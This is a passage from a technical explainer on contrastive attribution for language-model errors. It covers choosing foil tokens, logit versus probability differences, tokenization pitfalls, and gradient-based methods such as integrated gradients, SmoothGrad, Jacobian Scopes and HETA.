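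| Rank correlation of plain and contrastive maps | 5 medical occupations | 8 classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

In one study, people marked the words in 100 short biographies that explained the person's occupation. On average, they marked eight words when asked why someone was a surgeon and four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than, say, a physician. The contrastive maps matched the words people marked no better than the plain maps did.

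Agreement is nearly perfect with two classes because training changes their output weights by equal and opposite amounts, so evidence for one tends to count equally against the other. If "superb" adds 2 to the positive logit and subtracts 2 from the negative one, its contrastive score is 4. Doubling every score in this way leaves the ranking unchanged. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the changes cancel out only across the whole vocabulary, so two particular tokens, such as "barking" and "crying", can share most of their evidence.

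The size of the output space therefore probably explains part of the disagreement with Yin and Neubig. T5, which writes its answer as text from a full vocabulary, fits this explanation because its two kinds of map differed most. But T5 also has a different architecture from the other models, and GPT-2 still showed clearly lower correlations than RoBERTa even though it had an ordinary classification output.

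The number of classes can't be the whole explanation either, because RoBERTa's maps agreed more closely with eight classes of animal than with five occupations. Agreement seems to depend on whether the candidates share evidence. A text about a bird has little in common with one about a spider, while nurses and physicians both appear with words like "patient" and "hospital". Eberle and colleagues suggest that closely related labels might change their result, and they expect contrast to be most useful for models that generate text. They also found that the two kinds of map agreed more when the model was confident.

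The same seems to be true of image classifiers. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that, for a picture of a zebra and an elephant, plain relevance propagation produced the same map for both animals, while a contrastive version separated them. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, used a network that recognises 200 species of bird and images in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as supporting that species. Its share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 29% to 46% with a plain map and to 76% with a contrastive one.

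The contrastive map compared each species with all the others, weighting the others by their probability. Weighting the other 199 species equally produced maps that hardly differed from the non-contrastive ones. A large output space therefore helps only if the comparison concentrates on the few candidates with substantial probability.

### Logits or probabilities

Plain attribution involves a choice that contrast can avoid: whether to explain the target's logit or its log-probability. The gradient of the log-probability is

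∇log p(t) = ∇ℓ(t) − Σ p(w) ∇ℓ(w), where the sum runs over the vocabulary.

The second term compares the target with every token at once, in proportion to each token's probability. On 120 factual questions, Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a correlation of only 0.57 between the rankings of the prompt's tokens for the logit and for the log-probability. Subtracting the foil's score cancels the second term, which is the same for both tokens, so a difference of logits and a difference of log-probabilities give identical maps.

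A difference of probabilities does not. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.90 and the foil 0.003, and the analyst masks two parts of the input in turn. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Target | Foil | Odds | Fall in p(t) − p(f) | Fall in Δℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 0.90 | 0.003 | 300 to 1 | – | – |
| Part A masked | 0.60 | 0.002 | 300 to 1 | 0.299 | 0 |
| Part B masked | 0.60 | 0.030 | 20 to 1 | 0.327 | 2.7 |

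Part A supports the target and the foil equally, while part B favors the target. The difference of probabilities gives the two parts almost the same score, because the foil's probability is too small to affect the result. The logit difference gives part A a score of zero and part B a positive score.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, encountered this problem with systems that translate speech. When an English speaker says "I am curious", an Italian translation has to use "curioso" for a man or "curiosa" for a woman, and the researchers wanted to find the parts of the recording that determined the gender. They first applied Yin and Neubig's formula to probabilities. For translation into French, the resulting maps had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive ones.

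Replacing the difference with the ratio p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) lowered the correlation to 0.33. The ratio equals 1 / (1 + exp(−Δℓ)), so it depends only on the log-odds between the two candidates, but it flattens out near 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, argues for log-odds in general by pointing out that a rise from 99% to 99.9999% looks negligible as a probability but multiplies the odds by about 10,000.

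Conti and colleagues then gradually deleted the highest-scoring parts of each recording. When they used the probability difference, deleting 2% stopped the system from producing either form of the word in more than 80% of cases, so the deleted parts were ones the system needed to produce the word at all. When they used the ratio, the system still produced one of the two forms in more than 30% of cases after they deleted 20%. Among the words it still produced in either form after a 5% deletion, more than 70% of the feminine ones became masculine. This is stronger evidence for contrast than agreement with grammar rules, because it tests what the system relied on. However, the evidence comes from speech and a single kind of choice, and they leave open whether the ratio works better for other kinds of text generation.

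Masculine words turned feminine only about 30% of the time. Conti and colleagues suspect that the system writes the masculine form by default, unless something in the voice triggers the feminine. If so, the recording contains no evidence for the masculine form for a deletion to remove. Some errors in text may also come from defaults. If Qwen3-0.6B puts a comma after an opening phrase by default, the comma after "halls" appeared because the instruction against it was too weak, and the tokens with the highest positive scores may have had little effect.

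## How the foil token is chosen

A contrastive map depends on the foil token, which the analyst chooses before computing any scores. Suppose a model writes " Sydney" as the capital of Australia. If the foil is " Canberra", the scores show which context tokens favored the wrong city over the right one. If the foil is " Melbourne", they show which tokens favored one wrong city over another, which doesn't explain the error. If the foil is " a", which could have begun "a planned city", they mostly show why the model wrote a name at all.

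Everyday explanations also depend on the alternative being considered. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation of why he drank water rather than nothing, but a bad one of why he drank water rather than tea. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, reports that people choose which causes to mention mainly by contrasting what happened with an alternative. To explain why an insect is a fly and not a beetle, they would mention its five eyes and leave out the six legs that both insects have.

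Readers who aren't given a foil also assume their own, and *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* warns that it may not match the one used to produce the explanation. A heatmap published without its foil is therefore easy to misread.

### Where foils come from

Researchers who write their own test sentences can use minimal pairs, words that differ in only one respect, such as "themselves" and "herself". But a pair is usable only if the model produces one of its two words. Conti and colleagues took their pairs from recorded talks in which annotators had marked the correct and incorrect gender of each word. The main system they tested wrote one of the two French forms in only about 54% of cases, and they had to drop the other cases.

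Pairs can also come from a model's predictions. For half of the word pairs in their user study, Yin and Neubig measured how much probability GPT-2 gave to one word where the text had the other, in both directions, and kept the smaller value. "Wine" and "grape" scored highest of the ten pairs. The list also contains "fast" and "super", so the method finds words that GPT-2 predicts in each other's place, whether or not the contrast between them is interesting.

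A reference answer is a good source for the foil when only one token can be right. In one mathematics failure, Qwen3-0.6B wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4" and then added a "0". The value is 1.4148, so the foil has to be "1". In ordinary prose, the model's wording has usually diverged from the reference before the error, so the reference may contain no token that fits the position.

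The model's second most likely token is always available as a foil. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) describes a method for classifiers that always uses the second most likely class, and acknowledges that this may not be the contrast the user wants. This choice is riskier when explaining errors, because the runner-up can also be wrong, as " Melbourne" would be.

A stronger model from the same family may rank the right token higher. The Qwen3 models share a vocabulary, so a smaller model could have generated any candidate token taken from a larger one, though it may have given that token almost no probability.

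Finally, a person can name the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) recommends using the answer that people would most likely give, which its system predicts from answers people gave without help. This suits teaching, where the AI's advice is right and the foil is a likely mistake. In error diagnosis, the mistake is the target, so the person has to supply the correct token as the foil. The paper also suggests using the action that a medical guideline recommends, and this foil works unchanged in error diagnosis when the model's advice contradicts the guideline.

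### From ten candidates to one

Tan and colleagues combine several of these sources in a fixed order.

1. They check that the target is the token with the highest logit at its position.
2. They look at the model's ten highest-ranked tokens there and take the highest-ranked one that would lead to a more correct continuation.
3. If none would, they do the same with the top ten of a larger model: Qwen3-1.7B for Qwen3-0.6B, or Qwen3-8B for Qwen3-4B.
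4. If that fails too, a person thinks of a suitable token. Where several would do, they use the one that the original model ranks highest.

One programming failure shows what a good foil looks like. The task is to return the even digits between a and b, and one example has a = 8 and b = 2. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "for num in range" and then "(a", which produces an empty list whenever a is larger than b. The foil is "(min", which would have started an expression that works in either order.

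A foil must also return the model to a correct course when it replaces the target. The paper's main text requires actual recovery, but its appendix requires only that the foil would "plausibly" lead to a better continuation. Most IFEval failures ended up without a foil, which fits the stricter rule, since a person could nearly always name a token that meets the looser one.

The last condition is that the target's logit exceeds the foil's by more than 1. Tan and colleagues give two reasons for this threshold. A difference of 1 means the model favors the target over the foil by odds of 2.7 to 1. The threshold also allows for limited numerical precision, since running the model with 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers can change logits by up to about 0.5. In the worst case, the target's logit falls by 0.5 and the foil's rises by 0.5, which would erase a difference of 1 but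 not a larger one.

### What the recovery rule discards

Most failures do not get through.

| Share of failures | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| No target token | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| No valid foil | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Reported as kept | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |

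The columns add up to between 99.7% and 107.3%, so the figures are approximate. The kept shares may also be too high. They imply about 55 usable failures from IFEval, 37 from MATH and 53 from EvalPlus, but a later analysis of all the usable failures from these benchmarks covers only 21, 17 and 19.

Missing foils account for the most lost cases on every benchmark except EvalPlus, because the rule is strict. Read literally, it requires Qwen3-0.6B to replace the comma after "halls" with " and" and then finish the itinerary without a comma. A GAIA2 agent has to complete the rest of a task with many steps. The more work remains after the substitution, the more chances the model has to fail for an unrelated reason, and the rule then rejects a good foil.

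This produces a selection effect, because the remaining failures are those that a single token can repair, in models otherwise able to do the task. In these cases the model probably had what it needed but gave the wrong weight to something in the context, and attribution to context tokens is best suited to explaining that kind of error. When a model lacks the skill or knowledge for a task, no single token can fix the failure, so the case is excluded. Any figure for how often attribution explains a failure therefore applies only to repairable errors. Under these rules, at most about one in five IFEval failures can be analyzed as far as a heatmap.

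The rule is still useful. If the model recovers after the substitution, the analyst knows that the choice between those two tokens affected the outcome. Without that test, the foil might also lead to a wrong answer.

### How much the exact foil matters

Tan and colleagues considered relaxing the rule and checked whether other foils would have changed their maps. They picked 12 failures at random, constructed three additional pairs for each, and compared the ten tokens with the highest positive scores with the original top ten. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens appeared in both.

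The overlap between maps made with different foils is far greater than chance would predict. IFEval prompts average 54 tokens, and two random sets of ten from 54 would share about two. But much of the overlap is probably due to how the maps are made. Each is the target's own map minus a foil's map, so if the target stays the same, all the maps for a failure share one of their two components. Comparing them with the target's own map would have shown how much of the overlap comes from that shared component.

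The check also ignores negative scores, which an instruction that supports the foil should receive. Averaging over 12 failures can hide a few in which the maps disagree badly. Two maps can also share their top ten tokens but rank a different one first, as when a new foil for "barking" moved the emphasis from "dog" to "stop". The result makes it unlikely that most of the maps depend on an arbitrary choice between similar foils, but the check is too small to show that the choice is safe in any particular case.

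Yin and Neubig studied the same question on a much larger scale. For each target word, they computed GPT-2's contrastive maps for each of 10,000 foils in each of 500 sentences. They joined each foil's 500 maps into one list of scores, then used a clustering algorithm to group foils with similar lists. Similar evidence distinguishes the foils in each group from the target.

| Target | Some foils in one group | Context words that favored the target |
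|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | men's names, "his" |
| girl | window, fruit, box | words for people and what they do, such as "invented" |
| page | tabs, pages, icons | "a" |
| black | white, red, green | "venom", "relativity" |

Many groups follow distinctions that linguists use, such as gender for "he", animacy (whether a noun refers to a living being) for "girl", and singular versus plural for "page". When the foil for "page" was another singular noun, "a" no longer helped, and words related in meaning, such as "sheet" and "clicking", mattered instead.

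The pattern has exceptions, such as "mouse" and "fish" among the supposedly inanimate foils for "man". Yin and Neubig report in the main text that pronouns group by number as well as gender, but in the appendix they report no groups for number. Clustering algorithms always return groups, and they interpreted theirs by reading them.

Even so, the groups suggest a way to choose a foil. An analyst should first decide which distinction the model got wrong, then pick a foil that differs from the target in that respect and as few others as possible. Using "she" instead of "her" as the foil matters little, but using a man's name instead of a female pronoun changes the question being asked.

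### Spaces, split words and other traps

The correct foil after "halls" is " and" with its leading space. Without the space, the text would read "hallsand", and the scores would mostly reflect why the model started a new word. In the code example, the foil is "(min" with its bracket, because "min" alone would give "rangemin". The safest method is to write out the corrected text, run the tokenizer on all of it, and take the token at the target's position.

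Some tokens are both whole words and the beginnings of longer ones. Oh and Schuler (2024) point out in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron". The probability of " mat" after "I was a" therefore includes all the probability of "matron", and an analyst who uses " mat" as a foil is comparing the target with both words. This happens because the space between words belongs to the start of the next word, so nothing in " mat" marks the word as finished. Oh and Schuler correct for this by multiplying the word's probability by the probability that a new word follows it, then dividing by the probability that a new word starts where this one does.

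In an Italian example from Conti and colleagues, their system translated "student" as the feminine "studentessa", which it writes as the two tokens " studente" and "ssa". Multiplying the probabilities of these tokens gives 0.899. The masculine "studente" is the first token alone and has a probability of 0.908, so the rejected word looks more probable than the chosen one, and their probabilities add up to more than 1. After the correction, the masculine form has a probability of 0.004.

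The two words share their first token, so the logit difference at that position is zero and an attribution map would be blank. The outputs diverge at the next position, where the model produces either "ssa" or a token that starts a new word, so the analyst has to run the attribution there.

Fewer than ten words in the dataset had their order reversed in this way, and the correction did not significantly change how often deleting the top-scored parts of a recording switched a word's gender. The correction hardly affects an average over hundreds of words, but it matters a great deal when diagnosing a single word such as "studentessa". Yin and Neubig avoided the issue by using only words that form a single token. When the right alternative is a phrase or longer, the analyst needs a foil passage instead of a foil token.

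A foil that is a different part of speech from the model's word can only explain a grammatical choice. When Yin and Neubig compared "five" with words such as "the" and "to", the important context words were ones like "age" and "least", which call for a number. Those context words explain why GPT-2 wrote a number, but explaining why it wrote "five" requires another number as the foil.

Very unlikely foils have a similar effect, because almost everything in the context counts against them. Someone who chooses a foil without looking at the logits can easily pick one. But a foil with a much lower logit can still be the right one. In one IFEval failure, Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request and then give names in double angular brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First" where "<<" belonged. The right foil was "<<", even though its logit was 5.25 lower, which is odds of about 190 to 1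 against it.

### Several foils at once

Often several tokens would have been equally right. After "halls", the model could have written " and", a line break or " where". Tan and colleagues' rule picks the one with the highest rank, which is easy to reproduce but may rest on a tiny difference between logits. The analyst can instead compare the target t with a whole set S of acceptable tokens, by adding up their probabilities:

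log [p(t) / p(S)] = ℓ(t) − log Σ exp(ℓ(f)), where the sum runs over every foil f in S.

The gradient of this quantity is the target's gradient minus a weighted average of the foils' gradients. Each foil's weight is its share of the set's total probability.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed these weights for image classifiers, with every class except the target in the set. They proved that for gradient methods the result is the same, up to a constant factor, as explaining the target's probability after the softmax, so computing it takes only one backward pass. Eriksson and colleagues' bird experiments replicated Wang and Wang's work and favored this weighting over an equal one.

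Wang and Wang also considered using only the strongest competitor. For one photograph, their classifier gave 48% to the groove-billed ani, 25% to the fish crow and 18% to the shiny cowbird. The bird's head supported the ani, but it supported the cowbird more. A map that compared the ani only with the crow missed this. The weighted version gave the crow a weight of about 0.49 and the cowbird 0.35, so the effect was visible.

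The weighted map and the strongest-competitor map may differ little in practice. Eriksson and colleagues altered images slightly in the direction that each map indicated. Both of these maps raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy. The plain map and the equally weighted one mainly raised the target's logit, which doesn't help if the other logits rise with it. If one competitor holds nearly all the remaining probability, the weighted map is nearly the same as the strongest-competitor map.

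The important decision in tracing a language model's error is which tokens to include in the foil set. If the model writes a comma despite a rule against commas, almost any other token would have obeyed the rule. The set can therefore be the rest of the vocabulary, excluding tokens that contain a comma. When the model answers " Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital, the set should contain little besides " Canberra", because the rest of the vocabulary includes " Melbourne" and thousands of other wrong answers.

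Averaging can also hide what a single foil would reveal. Suppose the word "Shakespearean" in the itinerary prompt has these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Foil | Probability | Weight | Score of "Shakespearean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " and" | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| line break | 0.03 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| " where" | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The word favored the comma over " and" and " where", but favored a line break, as in verse, over the comma. These effects nearly cancel in the weighted score, 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.04, so the word appears to have made almost no difference. Averaging is safest over foils that need similar evidence, like those within one of Yin and Neubig's groups. For foils from different groups, separate maps are more informative. An analyst who cannot choose a foil can use a method that needs none, such as the gradient method Fisher Scope.

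## Gradient methods

With a target and a foil chosen, the analyst has one number to explain, the logit difference Δℓ, and needs a score for each context token. Gradient methods take the embeddings x₁, x₂, … of the context tokens, run a forward pass to get Δℓ, and run a backward pass to get a gradient for each embedding:

gᵢ = ∂Δℓ / ∂xᵢ.

The only change needed to make these methods contrastive is to start the backward pass from Δℓ instead of the target's logit. The methods differ in how they turn gᵢ into a single score and in the inputs at which they compute gᵢ.

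### Gradient norm and gradient × input

The gradient norm is the size of gᵢ. Yin and Neubig use the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), while other researchers use the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm), which is 5 for the gradient (3, −4). The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which Δℓ can change as the embedding moves, so moving this embedding a distance of 0.01 changes Δℓ by at most about 0.05. The change is that large only if the embedding moves along the gradient, which doesn't generally lead to another word's embedding.

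Gradient × input is the product gᵢ · xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. A small change to the embedding xᵢ changes Δℓ by about the dot product of gᵢ and that change. Setting the embedding to zero changes it by −xᵢ, so Δℓ should fall by about gᵢ · xᵢ. The estimate would be exact if the model were linear.

Multiplying the gradient by the input tends to give low scores to inputs with small values. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with images. If black pixels have the value 0, a map for a picture of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Few embeddings contain exact zeros, but a token with a small embedding will tend to get a small score.

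Some papers use the same name for an unsigned score. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) multiply the gradient and the embedding entry by entry and take the L2 norm of the result. For the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (3, −4), this gives about 8.5 instead of the dot product, −5, so the score doesn't show the direction of the token's effect.

### When both inputs matter and both gradients are zero

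*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) as a tiny neural network. At the point (1, 1), the inputs could stand for two places in a prompt that give the same wrong date, either of which is enough to make the model repeat it.

The inputs add up to 2, so f is 1, and a small change to either input leaves it at 1. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and both inputs score zero under the gradient norm and gradient × input. But setting both inputs to 0 would bring f down to 0, so together they account for the whole output. This problem is called saturation, because the inputs have already had their full effect. Removing one input at a time also gives each a score of zero, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are still 1.

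Attention can produce nearly flat spots like this. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.45 to each of two tokens with the same content, which have a value of 1, and 0.10 to a third token with a value of 0. Its output is 0.90. Masking one of the duplicates makes the softmax shift most of its weight to the other, so the output falls only to 0.82. Masking both reduces the output to 0. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and shows that it makes both gradients and single removals understate a token's importance. It could easily happen when a prompt repeats an instruction for emphasis.

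### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the flat spot by computing gradients all the way from a reference input r to the actual input x. For an output F, the score of one input is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. An embedding has many entries, so the analyst computes this score for each entry and adds them to get the token's score.

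With (0, 0) as the reference for the example above, the input at a fraction α of the way along the path is (α, α), so f = min(1, 2α). Each derivative is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so its integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance from 0 to 1 leaves 0.5 for each input.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
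| Removing one input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Integrated gradients scores always sum to the output at the actual input minus the output at the reference, a property called completeness.

When F is Δℓ, the sum of the scores measures how far the whole context moved the model's preference. Suppose Δℓ is 1.5 for the actual prompt and −0.5 for the reference. The scores then sum to 2.0, because the context turned a slight preference for the foil into a clear one for the target. If Δℓ is 1.2 at the reference instead, the scores sum to 0.3, and most of the preference isn't attributed to any token. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference where the output is near zero, but if a model writes commas by default, such a reference may not exist for a comma.

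In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two fall on the sloping part, so each input in the example gets 0.4 and the sum is 20% too low. With 25 steps, each input gets 0.48. If the scores don't add up to the difference in outputs, as completeness requires, the analyst needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

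They also used the method to find a flaw in a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. The phrase "how many" counted toward a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted toward a yes-or-no answer, a connection the model must have learned by accident from its training data.

Different sets of scores can pass the completeness check, so passing it doesn't make the scores correct. Scores of 1 and 0 would also add up to 1, and a path that raises x₁ to its full value before raising x₂ produces them. The straight path treats interchangeable inputs equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved that no other single path always does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the method still depends on assumptions, because each such proof fixes the kind of method and the path in advance.

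The choice of reference matters just as much. Starting from (0, 1) instead of (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of zero, because f is 1 along the whole path. The usual reference for language models is a sequence of zero embeddings, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that left-to-right models never learn to treat zeros as missing text.

Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along that path. In their example, LLaMA-3.2 described a person as "liberal" after reading a text, and the gradient norm highlighted the token "Columbia". Integrated gradients gave much larger scores to the earliest tokens, which obscured "Columbia". At α = 0.01, where the embeddings are almost zero, the gradients were very large and concentrated at the start of the text. They attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of models to give the first tokens a lot of attention regardless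 of their meaning. Further along the path, words like "and" often had the highest values.

The gradients may be so large near zero because transformers rescale hidden states to a standard size before each block, which magnifies changes to a tiny embedding. The scores from this path can still sum exactly to the change in the model's output, but much of the total comes from inputs that no text could produce.

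### Why gradients are noisy

Smilkov and colleagues gradually altered a photograph, so slightly that people could not tell the final image from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel changed sharply. A saliency map computed from a single input can therefore depend on details that don't affect the prediction.

One cause is that neural networks contain thresholds. An example adapted from Shrikumar and colleagues is the function y = max(0, x − 10). Gradient × input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 and a score of 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.01. The smooth activation functions in newer language models turn this jump into a steep slope. Depth makes the problem worse because the chain rule multiplies slopes across layers, so small changes in them can compound.

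Transformers add another difficulty. *LibraGrad* (2024) studied vision transformers and traced their unfaithful gradient scores to components that disturb the flow of gradients, whereas older image networks behave like linear functions around each input. Two small calculations show how multiplication and division can do this:

- Attention multiplies weights by content, and both depend on the input. In the simplest such product, F = x · x, gradient × input gives 2x², twice the output.
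- Rescaling divides a value by the overall size of the input. For F = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the output is 0.5, but the scores are 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero.

These errors don't come from random fluctuation, so averaging many gradients won't remove them.

Averaging is how SmoothGrad deals with the fluctuations. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time, and takes the mean:

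SGᵢ = (1/n) · Σ gᵢ(x + εₛ), where s runs from 1 to n and each εₛ is noise with standard deviation σ.

For a contrastive score, gᵢ is again the gradient of Δℓ. An analyst who wants a norm should compute it after averaging the gradients, because averaging the norms would not cancel the fluctuation. For example, gradients of +3 and −3 average to 0, but their norms average to 3.

Smilkov and colleagues got good maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps' plausibility by eye on 200 images and considered them more coherent than maps from plain or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that the network might really rely on scattered pixels, in which case a cleaner map would be less faithful.

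SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation. In the min example with 20% noise (σ = 0.2), only about one sample in 5,000 has noisy inputs that sum to less than 1, so nearly every gradient in the average is zero. With σ = 1, about 24% of samples have a nonzero gradient, but the noise is then as large as the inputs.

Adding noise to the input is also harder to justify for text than for images, because a noisy embedding almost never matches any token in the vocabulary, while a slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph. Even for images, *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that some noisy samples fall outside the valid range of pixel values and add more noise to almost every saliency map.

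### From a small change to a missing word

The gap between embeddings and words limits every gradient score. A gradient describes what happens when the embedding of "not" in "You are not allowed to use any commas" moves a tiny distance, to a point that matches no word. Deleting "not" is a different change, because it turns the prohibition into permission and moves every later token forward one place.

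Even for replacing an embedding with zeros, the estimate can be far off. With F = x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, so gradient × input predicts a fall of 2, but F only falls by 1. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give the general formula for the error of a gradient estimate:

error = ½ · |Δᵀ H Δ|.

Here Δ is the change to the embeddings, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between the two inputs. The Hessian describes how the slope changes. If the Hessian stays about the same, doubling Δ roughly quadruples the approximation error, and replacing a whole word makes Δ large.

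A gradient score is therefore good evidence of how sensitive Δℓ is to small changes in a token's current embedding. It also provides a low-compute estimate of the effect of removing the token, which is good where the model is nearly linear between the inputs with and without the token. But a token can score near zero and still be necessary, as in the min example, or score high even though removing it wouldn't change the output, as in the threshold example.

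### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues start from the last hidden state h, from which the model computes all its logits. For each context token, the Jacobian Jᵢ = ∂h / ∂xᵢ is a table of how every entry of h responds to every entry of the token's embedding. Computing the full table takes one backward pass for each entry of h, and there can be thousands. Liu and colleagues instead choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and compute

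scoreᵢ = ‖vᵀ Jᵢ‖,

the L2 norm of a vector–Jacobian product. This is just the gradient norm of the number v · h, so one backward pass gives the scores of all context tokens. The score is the fastest rate at which a small change to the token's embedding can move h in the direction v.

| Variant | Direction v | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | the target's output vector, u(t) | the target's logit |
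| Fisher Scope | the direction that changes the predictions most | the whole probability distribution |
| Temperature Scope | the direction of h itself | how confident the model is |

Semantic Scope is the ordinary gradient norm of the target's logit under a new name. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 had instructions on how to behave, and Semantic Scope linked the model's prediction "truthful" mainly to the word "deceive". The link makes sense, but the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether "deceive" raised or lowered the logit of "truthful".

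Making Semantic Scope contrastive takes one substitution. Since Δℓ = h · (u(t) − u(f)), as Tan and colleagues write it, the direction has to be v = u(t) − u(f). Suppose the output vectors are (2, 1) for the comma and (2, −1) for " and", and that a context token has the Jacobian

J = [3, 0; 0, 0.5],

with rows separated by the semicolon. For the comma alone, vᵀJ is (6, 0.5), and the score is about 6.0. For the contrast, v is (0, 2), vᵀJ is (0, 1), and the score is 1. The token mostly moves h in a direction that raises both logits equally, which does nothing for the choice between them.

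Fisher Scope needs neither a target nor a foil, because it measures how much the distribution as a whole changes. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. At the original input the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient method would give every token a score of zero. Fisher Scope therefore uses the second-order term. For a small change δ in h, the divergence is about ½ · δᵀMδ, where

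M = Σ p(w) · (u(w) − ū)(u(w) − ū)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and ū is the average output vector, weighted by probability. M is the Fisher information matrix, which depends only on the output vectors and the model's probabilities. Fisher Scope sets v to the leading eigenvector of M, the direction in which M is largest. Because the model has already computed everything in M, the method still needs only one backward pass.

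If only two tokens have any probability, M becomes

M = p(t) · p(f) · (u(t) − u(f))(u(t) − u(f))ᵀ.

Its leading direction is then that of u(t) − u(f), so Fisher Scope ranks the context tokens in the same order as the contrastive gradient norm. The user doesn't have to specify the foil, provided that the correct token is the only likely alternative to the target.

Errors often don't satisfy that condition. In the failure where Qwen3-0.6B wrote "First" instead of "<<", the odds against the foil were about 190 to 1, so the foil has very little weight in M and the scores would mostly reflect other choices. Using a single direction also loses information. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on 1,000 passages, the leading direction accounted for about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity on average, and ten directions accounted for about 65%.

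Fisher Scope is more suitable when many continuations would be acceptable. When LLaMA-3.2 translated a line of Dante, "mondo" had an obvious English equivalent, and Fisher Scope traced the prediction of "world" to it. When the model had to rephrase a whole clause, it spread its probability over several openings, and the influence came from several source words. Choosing one opening's logit to explain would have been arbitrary. But the Fisher map is the same whichever token the model then writes, so it can't show why a particular token was wrong.

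Temperature Scope measures how input tokens affect the length of h. If h grows longer without changing direction, the differences between logits grow in proportion and the distribution concentrates on the top tokens. Liu and colleagues designed the method for sequences of numbers, where many neighboring values are plausible and the aim is to explain how widely the predictions spread. In error diagnosis, it can help show which tokens made the model confident, but the score holds the direction of h fixed, and direction also affects confidence.

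### HETA

Pramanik and colleagues argue that gradients miss influence where the slope is zero but a larger change to the input would still affect the output. For each context token, their method, HETA, combines a second-order score with two measures that aren't gradients.

1. **Flow between tokens, Gᵢ.** HETA follows attention from layer to layer along paths from token i to the position of the prediction, and weights each contribution by the size of the information passed along. The values over all tokens sum to 1.
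2. **Second-order sensitivity, Sᵢ.** This measures how quickly the gradient of log p(t) changes as the token's embedding moves. The full Hessian would be far too large, so HETA multiplies it by random vectors of +1s and −1s and averages the size of the results.
3. **Information lost under masking, Iᵢ.** HETA masks the token, runs the model again, and computes the KL divergence between the original and new distributions.

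The final score is

scoreᵢ = Gᵢ · (β · Sᵢ + γ · Iᵢ),

with β and γ both set to 0.5 in the main experiments. Because Gᵢ multiplies everything else, it can outweigh a measured effect. Suppose token A has G = 0.6, S = 0.2 and I = 0.1, and token B has G = 0.1, S = 0.4 and I = 1.0. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.07, although masking B changes the prediction ten times as much.

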